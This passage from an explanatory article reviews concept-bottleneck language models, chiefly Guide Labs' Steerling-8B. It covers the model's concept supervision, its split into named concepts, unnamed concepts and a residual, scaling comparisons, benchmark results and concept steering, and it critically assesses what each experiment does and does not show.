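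The two models with concepts as input trained on the same data as the bottleneck, and at 150 million parameters both are more accurate than it. However, their inputs include a protein's true molecular weight, which gives some information about its hidden amino acids and which the bottleneck does not receive. Neither comparison isolates the effect of concept supervision.

The benefit for control is clearer. Ismail and colleagues hid 5% of a sequence, changed one of the 14 calculated properties and had the model predict the hidden part. The property moved in the intended direction almost every time, and on average three times as far as in models that took the concepts as input. Larger bottleneck models predicted sequences better but were no easier to control.

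### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs released *Steerling-8B* (2026), a general language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on concept labels from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means it fills in hidden tokens instead of always writing from left to right. It works through a text in blocks of 64 tokens.

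No suitable list of concepts existed for general text, so the developers made one. They had a language model tag 44 million passages, then grouped about 500 million tags into 33,732 concepts, ranging from subjects such as machine learning to features of tone. A smaller model then labeled the training corpus with these concepts. Pretraining used 1.2 trillion tokens, and a second stage added 150 billion.

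A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that it occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the model's probabilities for the hidden tokens in the passage. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the passage has a probability of 0.75.

Just before the output layer, the model splits its internal vector h into three parts:

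h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each concept has a learned vector, and the model sums these vectors, weighted by how active each concept is. The 101,196 unnamed concepts have no labels. The residual is whatever the concepts do not capture. Besides the token and concept losses, one loss trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones miss, and another penalizes overlapping information between the two groups.

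Because the residual is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to h. With the residual switched on, the output layer receives the same vector as it would without the split. The design therefore need not restrict what the model can predict, just as adding a residual to a finished image bottleneck could restore the original classifier. Randomly dropping parts of the residual during training pushes the model to use its concepts. In a test on a model with about 1 billion parameters, removing the residual entirely while leaving the unnamed concepts available reduced performance so much that the developers kept the residual.

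### Matched models at small scale

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module, using the same data and optimizer settings. The models used either the diffusion design or the ordinary left-to-right design, and had 10 million to 5 billion parameters before the module was added. For each kind of model, they estimated how quickly the lowest achievable loss falls as computation grows.

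| Design | Fall in loss with ten times the computation, no concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 13% | 15% |
| Diffusion | 11% | 15% |

As models get larger, the loss falls faster with concepts than without them. If concepts imposed a growing penalty, it would fall more slowly. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the faster fall is partly an artifact. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the concept module holds 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This wastes much of the smallest model's capacity and makes the improvement at larger sizes look steeper.

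These rates also don't show how large the gap is at any given budget. The budgets differ between models with and without concepts, and across both groups the largest is about 50 times the smallest, much less than the "three orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow rapidly within that range, but Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these runs.

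The researchers also used the small concept models to predict the loss of Steerling-8B. They predicted 2.61 and measured 2.72 (perplexities of about 13.6 and 15.2). This comparison tests whether the trend for concept models continues, but it doesn't show how a model without concepts would have done.

### Benchmarks without a matched model

The benchmark tables compare the full-size model, Steerling-8B, with other developers' models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The averages below cover seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, taken before the models were trained to follow instructions.

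| Model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B scores about 6 points below the average of the other six models, or roughly 10% in relative terms. It scores 10 points below LLaDA, also a diffusion model. After instruction training, on a partly different set of tests, it scores 33.6%, while the five models in that comparison average 45.4%.

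These differences don't isolate the accuracy lost to concepts, because the other models were trained with more computation and on different data. Madsen and colleagues also found that they had hidden too many tokens late in pretraining and included too little mathematics and code, mistakes unrelated to concepts. Correcting these mistakes in the second stage raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from about 30% to 46%. Measuring the accuracy lost to concepts would require an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way but without the concept module.

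### How much of the output comes from named concepts?

Madsen and colleagues report a *concept contribution* of 0.876 for Steerling-8B before instruction training. They take the absolute value of what the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual each add to a token's score, then divide the total for the two kinds of concept by the total for all three parts. If the named concepts add 1, the unnamed concepts 6 and the residual 1, the concept contribution is 7/8, or 0.875, although the named concepts supply only an eighth of the total. A high concept contribution therefore means that the residual is small, but concepts with human labels may still determine less than half of the output.

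People can interpret some of the unnamed concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. These interpretations may be accurate, but nobody specified the concepts in advance.

The named concepts affect the text, though at first they did so unreliably. After pretraining, the researchers tried to steer the model toward chosen concepts by adding the concepts' vectors to its internal state. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering, a failure the researchers associate with rarer concepts. They then added short phases that trained the model to respond to steering.

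Two versions of the model were trained on the same mixture of 10 billion tokens, one with the steering phases and one without. The version with them averaged 51.9% on five benchmarks, and the version without them averaged 52.0%. On scales from 0 to 2, the steering phases raised the presence of the chosen concept from 1.21 to 1.24 and the quality of the steered text from 0.99 to 1.14. Teaching the model to respond to its concepts therefore barely reduced benchmark accuracy here, but both versions already contained the concept module, so the test doesn't measure the module's own effect on accuracy.
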